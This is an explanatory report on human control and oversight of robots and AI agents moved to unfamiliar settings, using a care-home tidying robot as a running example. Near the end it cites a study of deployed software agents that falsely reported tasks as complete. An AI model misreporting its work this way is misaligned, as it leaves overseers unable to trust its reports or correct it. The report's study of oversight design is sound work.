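# Keeping autonomous and embodied AI under human control in settings it was not built for

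## What autonomous and embodied AI systems are and where they are built to work

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions, rather than only answering questions. Some agents use software tools to edit files, run programs, send messages and place orders. Others, called embodied AI, sense and act on the physical world through a machine such as a robot, a vehicle or a drone. Developers build and test both kinds for certain places, tasks and users, but customers often use them in other settings. Whether people can still direct, limit and stop a system in a new setting depends a good deal on how it works internally and on what has changed around it.

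In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) describe the field as the overlap of two older ones. An industrial arm that paints car doors has a body but almost no autonomy, while a software assistant that books travel has some autonomy but no body. They concede that the term is partly a marketing device, since roboticists have worked on many of the same problems for decades. The way movements are produced has changed, however. An engineer programs the painting arm's path and can read it back. A robot told to "clear the table" has to turn those words and a camera picture into a movement of its arm. It does this with a policy, a learned rule that turns what a system observes into its next action. Engineers don't write this rule themselves. It consists of millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, whose values are set during training.

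### Inside a vision-language-action model

Many general-purpose robots now run on a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a policy that turns camera images and an instruction in words, such as "put the mug in the sink", into robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey of the field by Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), divides the usual design into three components.

The first component, the visual encoder, cuts the camera image into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers representing what it shows. Developers usually use an encoder already trained on large collections of captioned web images. During robot training they freeze it or adjust it only lightly, so that it keeps what it learned about objects such as mugs and sinks.

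The language backbone is a large language model like those that power chatbots. A small adapter converts the patch numbers into the same form the backbone uses for words, and the backbone then processes the picture and the instruction together. The backbone also supplies general knowledge, such as the fact that a mug has a handle.

The action decoder turns the result into motor commands. Some decoders divide each movement into numbered steps and produce them one at a time. This is simple but slow, because the delay grows with the number of joints. Others compute the whole movement at once as a set of continuous values. A third design, flow matching, starts from random noise and reshapes it into a movement in a few rounds, which suits fast and delicate work. Many decoders also produce a "chunk", a run of future actions from a single observation. Chunks make motion smoother, but the robot may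 be acting on outdated information by the end of one. For example, a robot that performs 50 actions per second will move for a full second on a single observation if it plays a whole chunk of 50 actions.

The whole policy has a compact mathematical form. At each time step t the robot has an observation oₜ, made up of one or more camera images and, in many systems, readings of its own joints. It also has the instruction, l. The policy is a probability distribution over the next action aₜ:

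π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ, l; θ)

The formula gives the probability of each possible action, given the instruction and everything observed so far, and θ stands for the parameters. It produces a distribution for any images, including images of a room unlike anything in the training data. The robot will keep moving in such a room, so a separate component has to detect that the room is unfamiliar.

Most VLA models learn by imitation, also called behaviour cloning. People steer a robot through a task by remote control, or a simulator generates the run, and each recording pairs the observations and actions with a description of the task in words. Training then adjusts θ to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

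L(θ) = −E[ Σₜ log π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ, l; θ) ]

The sum runs over the steps of one demonstration, and E averages over the whole collection. A step adds about 0.7 to the loss if the model gave the demonstrator's move a probability of 0.5, and about 3 if it gave that move a probability of 0.05. Training therefore makes the model more likely to do whatever the demonstrators did.

This formula contains no term for harm. The model may learn to slow down near children if the demonstrators did, but if no child appeared in the recordings, the loss is the same whether or not the robot would slow down near one. In training, the observations come from the demonstrator's run, whereas in use they depend on the robot's own earlier movements, so a small error can lead it into positions that no demonstrator visited. Li and colleagues list this compounding of errors among the ways VLA models differ from models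 that only produce text.

Demonstrations are expensive, so developers train models in stages, first on web images and text and then on robot recordings. One of the main public collections, Open X-Embodiment, has about a million demonstrations from 22 types of robot at 21 institutions.

Nearly all modern VLA models use the three-part design, which Li and colleagues call universal. One exception, described in DoNews' *NEO‑VLA推出原生视觉‑语言‑动作机器人策略* (2026), is a model from Nanyang Technological University, SenseTime and Ropedia that has no separate visual encoder and feeds pixels almost directly into the backbone. When the team fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on robot data alone, it lost its ability to understand and produce text, and it succeeded in only 10.7% of attempts on a test of transfer to randomised scenes. When they mixed in data that exercised its general understanding, success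 rose to 69.4%. The choice of fine-tuning data can therefore greatly affect how a robot copes with unfamiliar surroundings.

### The leading models and how widely robots are in use

Google DeepMind released the Gemini Robotics 2 family in July 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) presents three models: a VLA model that can control an entire humanoid, a smaller one that runs on the robot without a network connection, and a reasoning model that talks with people and plans tasks lasting several minutes. The reasoning model does not move anything itself. According to *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu), it can hand movement to any lower-level VLA model, so the planning and acting models may come from different companies.

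NVIDIA's GR00T 2 followed in November. It is a world action model, a related type that also predicts how the robot's actions will change the scene. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) reports an average success rate of 71% across 50 tasks after one demonstration per task, and 95% after five. With no task-specific demonstrations, the model completed 40 of the 50 tasks at least once, which is a much easier standard to meet than a high average success rate. Software agents can also call GR00T 2 to run physical skills in sequence, which makes the distinction between software and embodied agents less clear.

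Physical Intelligence, an American company, released its π0.7 model in April. *机器人领域的OpenAI，来了？* (钛媒体) reports that it matched the company's own earlier specialised models on several tasks. The humanoid maker Figure published Helix 2.5 in September. In a more direct test than most of moving a robot to a new setting, Figure rented 30 homes that the robot had never entered and had it tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) gives the success rate as 56%, against 9% for a model without Figure's pretraining on recordings of human behaviour. *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (爱范儿, 2026) gives the count as 237 successes in 420 trials.

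Robots of this sort are still a small part of the total. Factories had about 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025 and installed more than 600,000 that year, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Most of the robots in use repeat a single job. *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), a federation release reprinted by LiveNews.co.nz, puts 2025 service robot sales at almost 250,000 professional units and 34.2 million consumer units, mostly household machines. These sales figures cover only a sample of 238 suppliers.

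About 7,000 full-size humanoid robots were sold in 2025. Most of their applications remain specialised, and many still need a person to steer the robot remotely. *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) cites shipments of roughly 2,500 humanoids in 2024 and a projection of around 82,000 for 2026. These counts probably differ in what they include, so a growth rate calculated from them would be unreliable, but the direction is clearly upward. The paper also points out that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes daily.

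### Build context and deployment context

A system's build context is the set of places, people, tasks, equipment and norms its developers trained and tested it for. Its deployment context is the set in which people actually use it.

To illustrate the difference, suppose a company trains a wheeled, two-armed robot to tidy private homes, and a care home for older people buys one through a local firm that adapts robots to new sites. This is plausible because Perlo and colleagues list elder-care homes among the existing uses of embodied AI, and Rachman and colleagues open with a care home in 2036 where humanoids carry coffee and make beds. All details and numbers in the table are illustrative.

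| What changes | Build context: private homes | Deployment context: care home |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | Living rooms and kitchens, ordinary lighting | Long corridors, wheelchairs, alarms, dim light at night |
| Task | Put away toys, clothes and dishes | Also collect laundry and clear meal trays |
| Body and tools | Standard gripper, camera at chest height | Wider gripper for laundry bags, camera mounted higher |
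| People and norms | Healthy adults who own the things on the floor | 60 residents, some frail or with dementia, plus staff and visitors |
| The model | 20,000 demonstrations in 200 homes | The same model after fine-tuning on 150 demonstrations in an empty wing |

Real deployments show most of these changes, though seldom all at once. Figure's test changed the surroundings and the objects but kept nearly everything else the same. The Chinese technology outlet 腾讯科技, in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, points out that the robot had already learned the three chores from data gathered elsewhere. The scoring was strict, and a trial failed if one toy remained on the floor or if a person had to step in for safety. Even so, the 56% result is for familiar chores in unfamiliar homes, and it would be a mistake to apply it to unfamiliar chores or to residents who cannot step out of the way.

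In October, Physical Intelligence opened a service that lets outside companies change both the task and the robot body. Customers upload recordings from their own robots, fine-tune the company's model on them and run the result at their own sites. *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), from Physical Intelligence, shows partners working on jobs as different as machine parts and an autonomous wheel loader in Utah that fills dump trucks with no operator inside. According to Parada, Google's on-device model can adapt to a new two-armed body within hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. This makes it easier to use a robot outside the setting it was built for. Two hundred examples may well teach a policy how a new gripper closes, but they are unlikely to include many of the situations that make a care home different from a house.

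A hardware change can matter even if the model stays the same. Stanford Law School's *World Foundation Models and the Oversight of Physical AI* lists sensor placement, delay, payload and motor limits among the things that can change the consequences of the same model output. If the care home's installer mounts the camera higher, every image the policy receives differs slightly from those it was trained on.

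Engineers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the data a system was trained or tested on and the data it meets in use. A change of context often causes one, but context can also change while the data stays almost the same. For example, a walking frame beside a bed in a private home might be left over from a past injury, and the robot does well to put it in a cupboard. In a care home, the frame's owner needs it beside the bed at night. The two scenes can look almost the same to the camera, so comparing images will not reveal that the norm for handling the frame has changed.

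One way to manage all this is to define an operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which a system's designers mean it to work. The term comes from automated driving, where a developer can list types of road, speeds and weather. An ODD for the tidying robot might specify indoor use on one level, in normal room lighting, with objects under three kilograms and no unsupervised small children. Because the ODD is a declaration rather than a fact about the robot's history, it can be narrower than the build context or, if the developer is careless, wider. It also has to stay current. Stanford Law School calls for renewed validation after each material change to the model, the hardware or the environment, together with a documented decision that the system "remains within its approved operating conditions." Conditions such as lighting and weight are fairly easy to state and check.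 In the walking frame example, it is just as important that people can move their own belongings back, but few developers would think to write that condition down.

### Three senses of "safe"

People who call a robot safe may mean different things. Action safety means that the robot does not collide with anyone and stays within limits on force, speed and reach. Decision safety means that it chooses the right action for the context. Human-centred safety means that it stays predictable, understandable and trustworthy to the people around it over weeks of living alongside it.

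The robot can take the walking frame with perfect action safety, lifting it gently, touching nobody and rolling it away at walking pace, but the decision to take it is still dangerous. If the robot does this on some nights and not on others, residents may also stop trusting it or start hiding things from it, which would be a failure in the third sense. Perlo and colleagues give a smaller example of a bad decision, in which a humanoid puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table.

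Robotics has decades of experience with action safety, and some people in the field regard it as close to solved. That is fair for a fenced factory arm but seems premature for robots that walk among people, since the robotics federation still lists safety standards among the obstacles to wider use of humanoids. Decision safety is newer, because a robot on a fixed path had hardly any decisions to get wrong. It also depends far more on context. For example, the same limit on gripping force protects a wrist in any building, but a robot deciding whether an object is out of place has to consider who lives there.

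### Why familiar software safeguards weaken in the physical world

Software engineers have four ways of dealing with a program they do not fully trust. They run it in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment that contains any mistakes. They do a dry run, in which the program lists what it would do without doing it. They log every action. If something goes wrong, they roll the system back to an earlier state. These methods work well because a program's environment is itself data. A developer can copy a folder exactly, so a test on the copy shows what would happen to the original, and restoring yesterday's version undoes today's damage.

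The sandbox, the dry run and the log all have counterparts for robots, but each is only an approximation. Simulation replaces the sandbox, but Stanford Law School warns that it may simplify friction, visibility, sensor noise, the behaviour of objects or the way people move. A policy can do well in simulation and still fail on a real floor. A learned model of the world can replace the dry run by predicting the result of a movement, but the prediction may be wrong in exactly the unusual cases where someone would want to check. A robot's log records what its sensors registered and what commands it sent, so if a blanket hid a resident's foot from the camera, the foot will be missing from the log too.

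Rollback works least well for household robots because, although they can undo many mistakes, such as taking the wrong book off a shelf, they cannot reverse a scald or a broken hip. Requiring approval is also difficult. An engineer can make a program wait at a checkpoint until somebody approves the next step, but a robot has no time to wait when a cup is falling, and even standing still can be the wrong thing to do when it is holding something hot.

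Software agents and robots differ here in degree, since software agents also take actions that nobody can undo. An agent can send an email to the wrong person, transfer money, publish a private document or delete the only copy of a file. A sandbox is also less useful for such actions, because a copy of a company's files does not include its customers or its bank. The difference depends on whether an action stays within an environment that its operators can copy and restore, which is true of many actions by software agents but almost none by robots around people.

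### Control and oversight

If nobody can undo a robot's mistakes, it matters a lot who can prevent them. Laws and company policies tend to require "human oversight" for this, often without defining it. Control is the power to direct, limit or stop a system, while oversight is watching and reviewing it, with or without that power. In the care home, a nurse who can reach a working stop button has control, and a manager who reads the incident list on Fridays exercises oversight.

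Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control from oversight mainly by when each happens and at what level. Control, in their account, happens before or during operation and aims to prevent failures. Oversight happens afterwards, or at the level of policy and governance, and it finds failures, repairs them or gives people reasons to avoid future ones. Some oversight, such as an alarm that alerts a person to unusual behaviour, also aims to prevent failures. But this works only if the person can then act, so preventive oversight always requires some control.

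How a system is classified depends partly on where one draws its boundary. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a factory line with a human inspector at the end, which can be described as an automated line that a person oversees or as a single system that includes the person. They leave that choice to management but want it stated, along with the purpose of the supervision and how it achieves that purpose. They are more critical of arrangements in which a person merely approves what the machine has already settled, because this kind of "human in the loop" meets a formal requirement but provides only the appearance of supervision.

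Their account also explains why moving a system to a new setting makes it harder to control. Control needs either limits defined in advance or a person who can judge in real time what to allow. Limits defined in advance work well for a fuel injector pump, because engineers know the whole system and every state it can be in. Drawing on classical control theory, Manheim and Homewood argue that if the context changes or the range of actions is unbounded, engineers cannot design controls that limit failures, at least until someone can build reliable world models with provable properties.

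This is too strong as a general claim. The force limit on the care-home robot's gripper works as well in a corridor as in a kitchen, because it refers only to the robot's own body. The argument is much stronger for limits whose meaning depends on the setting. "Put things back where they belong" worked well enough in the setting the robot was built for, but in the care home it leads the robot to put the walking frame in the cupboard. The same holds for limits that developers put into a model through training. Manheim and Homewood also count those as control, and regard losing such a limit through later fine-tuning as a failure of control.

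Where limits set in advance no longer work, control depends on people, and Manheim and Homewood insist that those people must understand the system well enough to recognise a failure. A night nurse who has never learned why the robot moves furniture may watch it roll the frame away and not realise that anything is wrong. Philosophers and engineers who write about meaningful human control similarly want the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and its behaviour to be traceable to a person who understands it.

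## What makes human control meaningful

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input after launch. According to Wood (2026) in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British campaign group, coined it in 2013 when he called on the British government to regulate such weapons. Moyes wanted human control over each attack, and Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit his group with making that demand central to the discussion. The idea became popular before anyone had defined it precisely. UN negotiators now prefer "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which Wood regards as a later version of the same idea.

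Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven defined meaningful human control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), and much of the later work builds on their definition. They thought the same standard should apply wherever a machine can affect someone's life or physical integrity, including on roads and in healthcare, and they wanted conditions that engineers could design for.

### Why a person in the loop is not enough

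A person can be "in the loop", meaning they take part in the machine's decisions, and still have almost no control. An operator may only press a button by reflex when a light comes on. An operator with more influence may still misjudge what the machine can do, or be in no state to respond when needed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. If a government simply names an operator as responsible, a court may be unable to convict them, and a conviction might well be unfair.

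Suppose this report's hypothetical care-home robot asks the night nurse to approve "tidy room 14". She taps yes without knowing that this also approves removing a walking frame.

Software agents have a similar problem. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, distinguishes an advisory review from an effective gate. In an advisory review, the system records a person's rejection of a change, but the agent may still be able to make the change. A gate connects the reviewer's decision to a mechanism that alters what the agent can do next.

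### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza about when people are responsible for their everyday actions. The theory holds that a person must have "guidance control" over the action. First, the mental process behind the action must respond to reasons, so that a strong reason against acting would have stopped the person in a wide enough range of situations. A man with severe agoraphobia who can't go outside to help an injured stranger fails this condition, because he sees the reason to help but cannot act on it. Second, the process must be the person's own. A brainwashed woman may respond well to reasons but still fail this condition, because the reasons are somebody else's.

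When someone acts through a robot, the robot is part of the process that leads to the action. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore apply both parts of the theory to people and machines taken together, and derive two necessary conditions.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. They borrow the test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which asks what would happen if things were different. For the walking frame, the test would be:

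- If a resident needed the frame beside the bed, the robot would leave it there.
- If nobody needed the frame, the robot would put it away.

Both statements have to hold across a wide range of circumstances, and a good track record does not show that they do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that reliably told wolves from huskies by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

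The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The standard example is a drunk driver, who is incapable at the moment of the crash but responsible for the earlier choice to drink. Similarly, a designer may be responsible for an accident even when the operator is blameless. If programmers know a weapon's limits but leave the moral decisions to commanders, and the commanders accept that role but overrate the weapon, the condition is not met because no one person has both kinds of understanding.

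A system can meet both conditions and still be used to do wrong. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, and is guilty largely because of that control.

Reasons also differ in how directly they bear on a particular act. Proximal reasons are immediate and narrow, such as a reason to brake now. Distal reasons are broader and more lasting, and include plans, values and the commitments that come with a job. A self-driving car can brake and merge faultlessly and still fail to follow its passenger's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that the difference matters more for agents that make many small decisions. They imagine a software agent that manages a research leader's mail and calendar. It has a decent reason for every meeting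 it declines, but by the end of the week most of the declined meetings are with students, whom she has a duty to supervise. The tidying robot could fail in the same way. It might have a good reason for each newspaper and cardigan it puts away, but after a month the residents' rooms would look as impersonal as hotel rooms.

### Four properties an engineer can work on

An engineer told to make a robot "track the relevant reasons" needs to know which reasons are relevant. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) proposed translating tracking and tracing into four more practical properties. They developed these properties through structured brainstorming across several disciplines and illustrated them with automated cars and hiring software. They did not test whether systems with these properties are easier to control.

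The most useful of the four is an explicit moral operational design domain, or moral ODD. An ordinary ODD sets out where a system can work, and a moral ODD adds where and how it should. For example, a hammer can be used as a weapon, but that is not an acceptable use. To write a moral ODD, developers first model the people, objects and relationships in a setting. They then find out which moral reasons matter there, for example through interviews and workshops with the people affected, who may have conflicting reasons.

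The system also has to stay inside the domain. A geofence can enforce a physical boundary by keeping a machine out of a mapped area. Moral boundaries are harder to enforce, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues concede that they will remain blurred. They conclude that people must be able to judge when to depart from those boundaries, and to decide that a system does not belong in a setting at all. The Delft dissertation *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* proposes a supervisory layer that encodes human reasons in machine-readable form and evaluates a car's planned trajectories against them.

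The tidying robot's ordinary ODD, with its single level and three-kilogram limit, would let it into any bedroom on the ground floor. A moral ODD for the care home might let it in only if the resident agrees, forbid it to move walking frames, glasses or call buttons, and require it to leave belongings within their owner's reach. A geofence could keep the robot out of a bedroom until someone lifts the restriction. The ban on moving certain objects works only if the robot recognises them, and what counts as "within reach" depends on the resident.

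The second property is that the people and the machine have compatible models of the task, each other's abilities and who is in charge. Driving becomes dangerous if the driver believes the automation is in control while the automation treats the driver as in control. In the care home, staff need to know that the robot treats anything on the floor as clutter unless told otherwise. The robot's model of people has to allow for residents who can't step aside or are slow to answer.

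Third, people must have both the ability and the authority to act on their responsibility. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt a rule from earlier work on human-machine systems, which amounts to:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

People should have the authority to control whatever they are responsible for, and the ability to control whatever they have authority over. Suppose a manager makes a night nurse responsible for a robot. She may not change its instructions, because only the installer has the password, so she is responsible for more than she has authority over. She may stop the robot, but she is often two floors away and unable to do so. The manager can fix this by giving her more means of control or by making her responsible for less.

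The last property is an explicit link between what the machine does and the people whose decisions led to it. Anyone who makes a morally significant decision about the system should know at the time that they are responsible for it, and an investigator should be able to find that decision later. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may be stricter than the original tracing condition. In the care home, the installer's choice to keep the household version's list of "clutter" is such a decision, but an installer who regards it as a default setting will probably not record it.

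### What a move alone can undo

All of these conditions depend on how a machine relates to the people around it and to its setting. They may no longer be met after the machine is moved to a new setting, even if nobody changes the machine itself.

Tracking can fail because different reasons become relevant in a new setting. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue, for instance, that a service robot in healthcare should respond more to signs of distress than one in a shop, so a response that was good enough in the shop may be inadequate on a ward. On a strict reading of Nozick's test, the tidying robot never tracked anyone's reasons about walking frames, and the move only exposed this, as a husky in the snow would expose the classifier. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask only for enough responsiveness for the purpose, and a crude rule may have been enough among healthy adults who could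 fetch their own things back. On either view, the robot's good record in private homes is weak evidence of how it will perform in the care home.

When a household robot is moved to a care home, tracing can fail even though everyone knows as much as before, because no one understands both the robot and the residents. The developer's engineers have never met the residents, and the nurses do not understand the robot. Staff may also be less able to intervene, since a homeowner was often in the same room as the robot and the night nurse usually is not. The records of past decisions are still available, but those decisions were made for other people's houses.

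People can sometimes restore control without changing the machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might remain under meaningful control if it drives in separate lanes from them. The care home could similarly fix a rack for walking frames beside each bed and mark the rack as off limits on the robot's map.

### When a person has to decide

People who accept that a person's presence is not enough still disagree about timing. Human Rights Watch and Article 36 want people to control individual attacks, not only the overall operation. The robot ethicist Peter Asaro holds that an operator must take a "near-time decision" to start each attack. The argument is that current machines cannot apply the legal tests of necessity, discrimination and proportionality as circumstances change, so a person has to apply them to the situation at the time.

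Wood considers this demand in effect a ban. It would rule out anti-missile systems that already fire without approval for each shot, and arguably ordinary artillery, since nobody controls a shell as it lands. He argues that limits set beforehand can be enough. His main example is an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from tractors. A commander who knows this can keep it away from farmland, or use it only at night, when farmers are indoors and tanks may still be out. Limits on range, operating time and permitted targets narrow the possible outcomes further. On this view, people can keep control by setting the rules the weapon follows, even if nobody supervises it while it follows them.

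Wood also denies that a system has to track moral reasons. Suppose a smart thermostat has cooled an office to suit its owner, and a colleague who becomes ill in the cold visits. According to Wood, the owner still controls the thermostat and has simply forgotten a duty. This is persuasive for a thermostat because the owner knows what it will do, but less so for a robot with a learned policy, since the person who sets its limits may have no idea how it will treat an object it has never seen. Wood assumes competent users acting in good faith and excludes systems that keep learning during use.

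Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take a position between the two. They agree that a person can control a weapon from a distance in space and time, but they doubt that existing military procedures guarantee such control, because commanders may not understand the weapon or feel that its actions are their own.

How well limits set in advance work seems to depend on whether acceptable and unacceptable cases occur at different times or places. Tanks and tractors are used at different hours, but laundry, walking frames and frail people are in the same bedrooms day and night. A rule that the robot clears the dining room only between meals could work without anyone watching each movement. In a bedroom, it would be safer for the robot to ask the resident first.

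### Anticipatory oversight

Baum and colleagues try to combine approving individual actions with reviewing overall patterns. There is little point in having an agent if a person must approve every small action, but a person who reviews only overall patterns may find problems after the harm has happened. They draw on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account of supervision, in which a supervisor plans a task, teaches it to the machine, monitors, intervenes and learns from the result. Monitoring becomes less practical as automation grows, and human attention drifts anyway, so more of the supervisor's work has to happen before the agent starts and after it finishes.

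Baum and colleagues call the person in charge the principal. Before the agent starts, the principal writes a "normative agenda" with four kinds of content. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Content | What it settles | Care-home example |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | What to pursue, and what comes first | Clear walkways before collecting laundry |
| Authorisation boundaries | What the agent may and may not do | Enter bedrooms only with agreement; never move walking frames |
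| Considerations | Values to weigh when the rules don't decide | Residents' independence matters more than neatness |
| Escalation triggers | When to hand over to a person | An unknown object, an objection, or the same belongings moved three times in a week |

This is more than a list of rules because the considerations hold by default but can give way to other reasons. For example, the research leader's agent may normally decline unsolicited requests from journalists, but not if the journalist turns out to be an old collaborator. The escalation triggers bring a person back in during operation, so anticipatory oversight supplements live supervision.

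An agenda has no effect unless something makes the agent follow it. Baum and colleagues list three ways to do this: training the model to respond to the agenda, restrictions inside the agent's decision process, and external restrictions such as sandboxes and monitors. After a period of work, the principal compares what the agent did with the agenda and revises it. The research leader may never have written down that students come first, and may realize she thinks so only when she sees a week of declined meetings. This cycle works only if the agenda can include reasons as well as fixed rules, the principal can check the agent's record against it, and revisions take effect without retraining the model every time.

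The process can break down in four places. In a specification failure, the agenda is incomplete or unsuitable, as when the manager forgets to mention hearing aids. In a translation failure, the system can't put the agenda into a form the agent can use. The manager may have written that independence matters more than neatness, but the software accepts only a list of forbidden objects. In a compliance failure, the robot receives the rule but moves the frame anyway. In an inspection failure, nobody compares the record with the agenda, because they are careless or the record is unreadable.

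Baum and colleagues hold the principal responsible for poor specification and careless inspection, and the provider responsible for translation failures, compliance failures and unreadable records. If everyone did their part and harm still followed, the principal owes the people affected an explanation, because the principal had an earlier chance to take precautions, but does not necessarily owe them an admission of fault.

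All this paperwork may create an illusion of control. A care home could have a well-written agenda, a schedule of inspections and a file of revisions while its robot behaves exactly as it would without them. Baum and colleagues accept that their framework cannot prevent this and claim only that it makes the illusion easier to recognise. Their definition of tracking suggests checking whether the robot's behaviour changes when someone changes a line of the agenda. If it doesn't, the agenda is not controlling the robot, though even an agenda that does control it may be a bad one.

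Baum and colleagues cite a study of deployed software agents that found eleven kinds of failure, including agents that reported a task as complete when it was not. They conclude that if high-risk agents need anticipatory oversight and present systems can't support it, deployment of those agents should wait. Their framework is also difficult to apply to the care home because it covers a single human principal, while managers, nurses, families and residents all have a say in how a care home is run. They leave such cases to later work.

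### When reasons don't settle the matter

Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that weighing the relevant reasons often does not yield an answer. Tracking seems to presuppose that it does. In an example he takes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, someone must choose between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career may be better, yet it would be odd to call them exactly equal and toss a coin. The same can happen in the care home. A resident likes to keep books and slippers on the floor around his chair, where he can reach them, but he could trip on them. His independence and his safety both matter, and there may be no fact about which matters more.

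Kozlovski considers three ways of deciding which reasons a system should track and finds that none eliminates conflicts between them. A system could track only good reasons and ignore bad motives, but the conflict is often between good reasons. A moral operational design domain (ODD) rules out some options but leaves others undecided. A rule that distal reasons always override proximal ones does not help when two distal reasons conflict, as independence and safety do here.

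He also describes two accounts of how people cope. In one, they pick a more precise standard, somewhat arbitrarily. In the other, from the philosopher Ruth Chang, they commit to an option and thereby give themselves a new reason for it. Chang's account suggests that the resident should decide about the slippers, since it is his life. If the robot's software settles the matter by default, the choice may not trace back to anyone. Kozlovski's argument shows that someone has to specify who decides when the reasons run out, though it does not refute the tracking condition. An escalation trigger could send such cases to the person chosen to decide.

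Another objection is that a machine may be unable to perceive the facts that determine whether an act is harmful. Suppose someone is pressing hard and repeatedly on the chest of an old man lying on the floor. If his heart has stopped, this is cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) and may save his life. If he is conscious and struggling, it is an assault. If he refused resuscitation in advance, it goes against his wishes even though his heart has stopped. A camera and a force sensor can register the force of the pushes and might detect the struggling, but they can't detect the purpose of the pushes or a refusal he gave last year.

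*When Exceptions are the Norm* (2019) shows how difficult consent between people and robots is in general. The law sometimes presumes consent that nobody gave, and some acts are crimes even when the other person agreed to them. A robot that relied on consent would have to judge whether someone can give it and make sure they have the information they need. Even experienced carers find that hard with residents who have dementia.

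This is a serious objection to any plan for a robot to work out what is permitted from its sensors alone. It is weaker against tracking as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven define it, because their "system" includes people and institutions. A care plan can record a refusal of resuscitation, or a wish to keep the walking frame by the bed, and a nurse can answer the robot's questions. Control then depends on the care plan being current and the nurse being available.

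### What Tesla drivers reported

Most work on meaningful human control relies on thought experiments or analyses of accidents. *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025) instead uses interviews with 103 drivers who used Tesla's Autopilot or Full Self-Driving Beta. Both systems steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over.

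The researchers recruited drivers through Tesla groups on social media and through referrals, and interviewed them over Zoom for 78 minutes on average. Participants worked through the questions largely on their own, to limit the interviewer's influence, and described when they had felt unsafe and how their trust had changed. The researchers did not mention meaningful human control to them, but applied the two conditions afterwards, treating a driver's expectations of the car as the reasons the car should track.

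Tracking failed where the car did not meet drivers' expectations of safety. Suryana and colleagues attribute this to technical limitations, bad weather, poor road infrastructure, and gaps between the system's performance and its users' satisfaction. Tracing varied with how consistently drivers followed the safety instructions, how confident they were, and which of the two systems they used.

These interviews cannot show how common such failures are, because the participants were volunteers, many presumably enthusiasts, who reported on their own behaviour. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* (2024), an earlier analysis of the same material, used only 99 of the interviews after quality checks. Drivers' expectations are also a weak substitute for moral reasons, since drivers can expect the wrong things and their expectations can leave out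 the reasons of nearby pedestrians and cyclists.

The findings on tracing are more striking because Tesla chose its Beta users partly by their safety scores and told them to keep their hands on the wheel at all times. These drivers were probably more careful than most, yet they did not follow the instructions consistently. The tracking results also fit the argument about moves, since the same car with the same driver could meet expectations on a well-marked road in dry weather and fail to meet them in heavy rain.

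## What goes wrong when a system is moved or adapted

A robot can fail in a new place for several reasons. Its cameras may deliver images unlike those in its training data, or small errors may build up over a longer task. It may have learned a rule that only happened to work in training. The new place may also have norms that the developer never considered. Fine-tuning on local data corrects some of these problems, but it can weaken abilities and restraints the robot already had.

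### Changes in images, wording, layout and body

Researchers often study distribution shift by changing one feature of a test at a time. Many start from LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks on which leading VLA models succeed more than 90% of the time. That score is poor evidence of how the models would perform in new settings because, as Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO*, the test tasks match the training tasks except for tiny differences in where the objects start.

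*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten VLA models while changing seven features one at a time. The table gives success rates for two of the models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0, which scored 97.1% and 94.2% on the unchanged tasks. The last column is for MCF-Proto, a newer model from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026).

| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | MCF-Proto |
|---|---|---|---|
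| Camera position and field of view | 59.7% | 15.8% | 69.7% |
| Starting pose of the arm | 37.2% | 6.6% | 66.0% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% | 80.1% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | 98.3% |
| Background textures | 92.4% | 78.5% | 93.3% |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 79.4% | 84.0% |
| Object layout | 77.1% | 70.4% | 82.1% |

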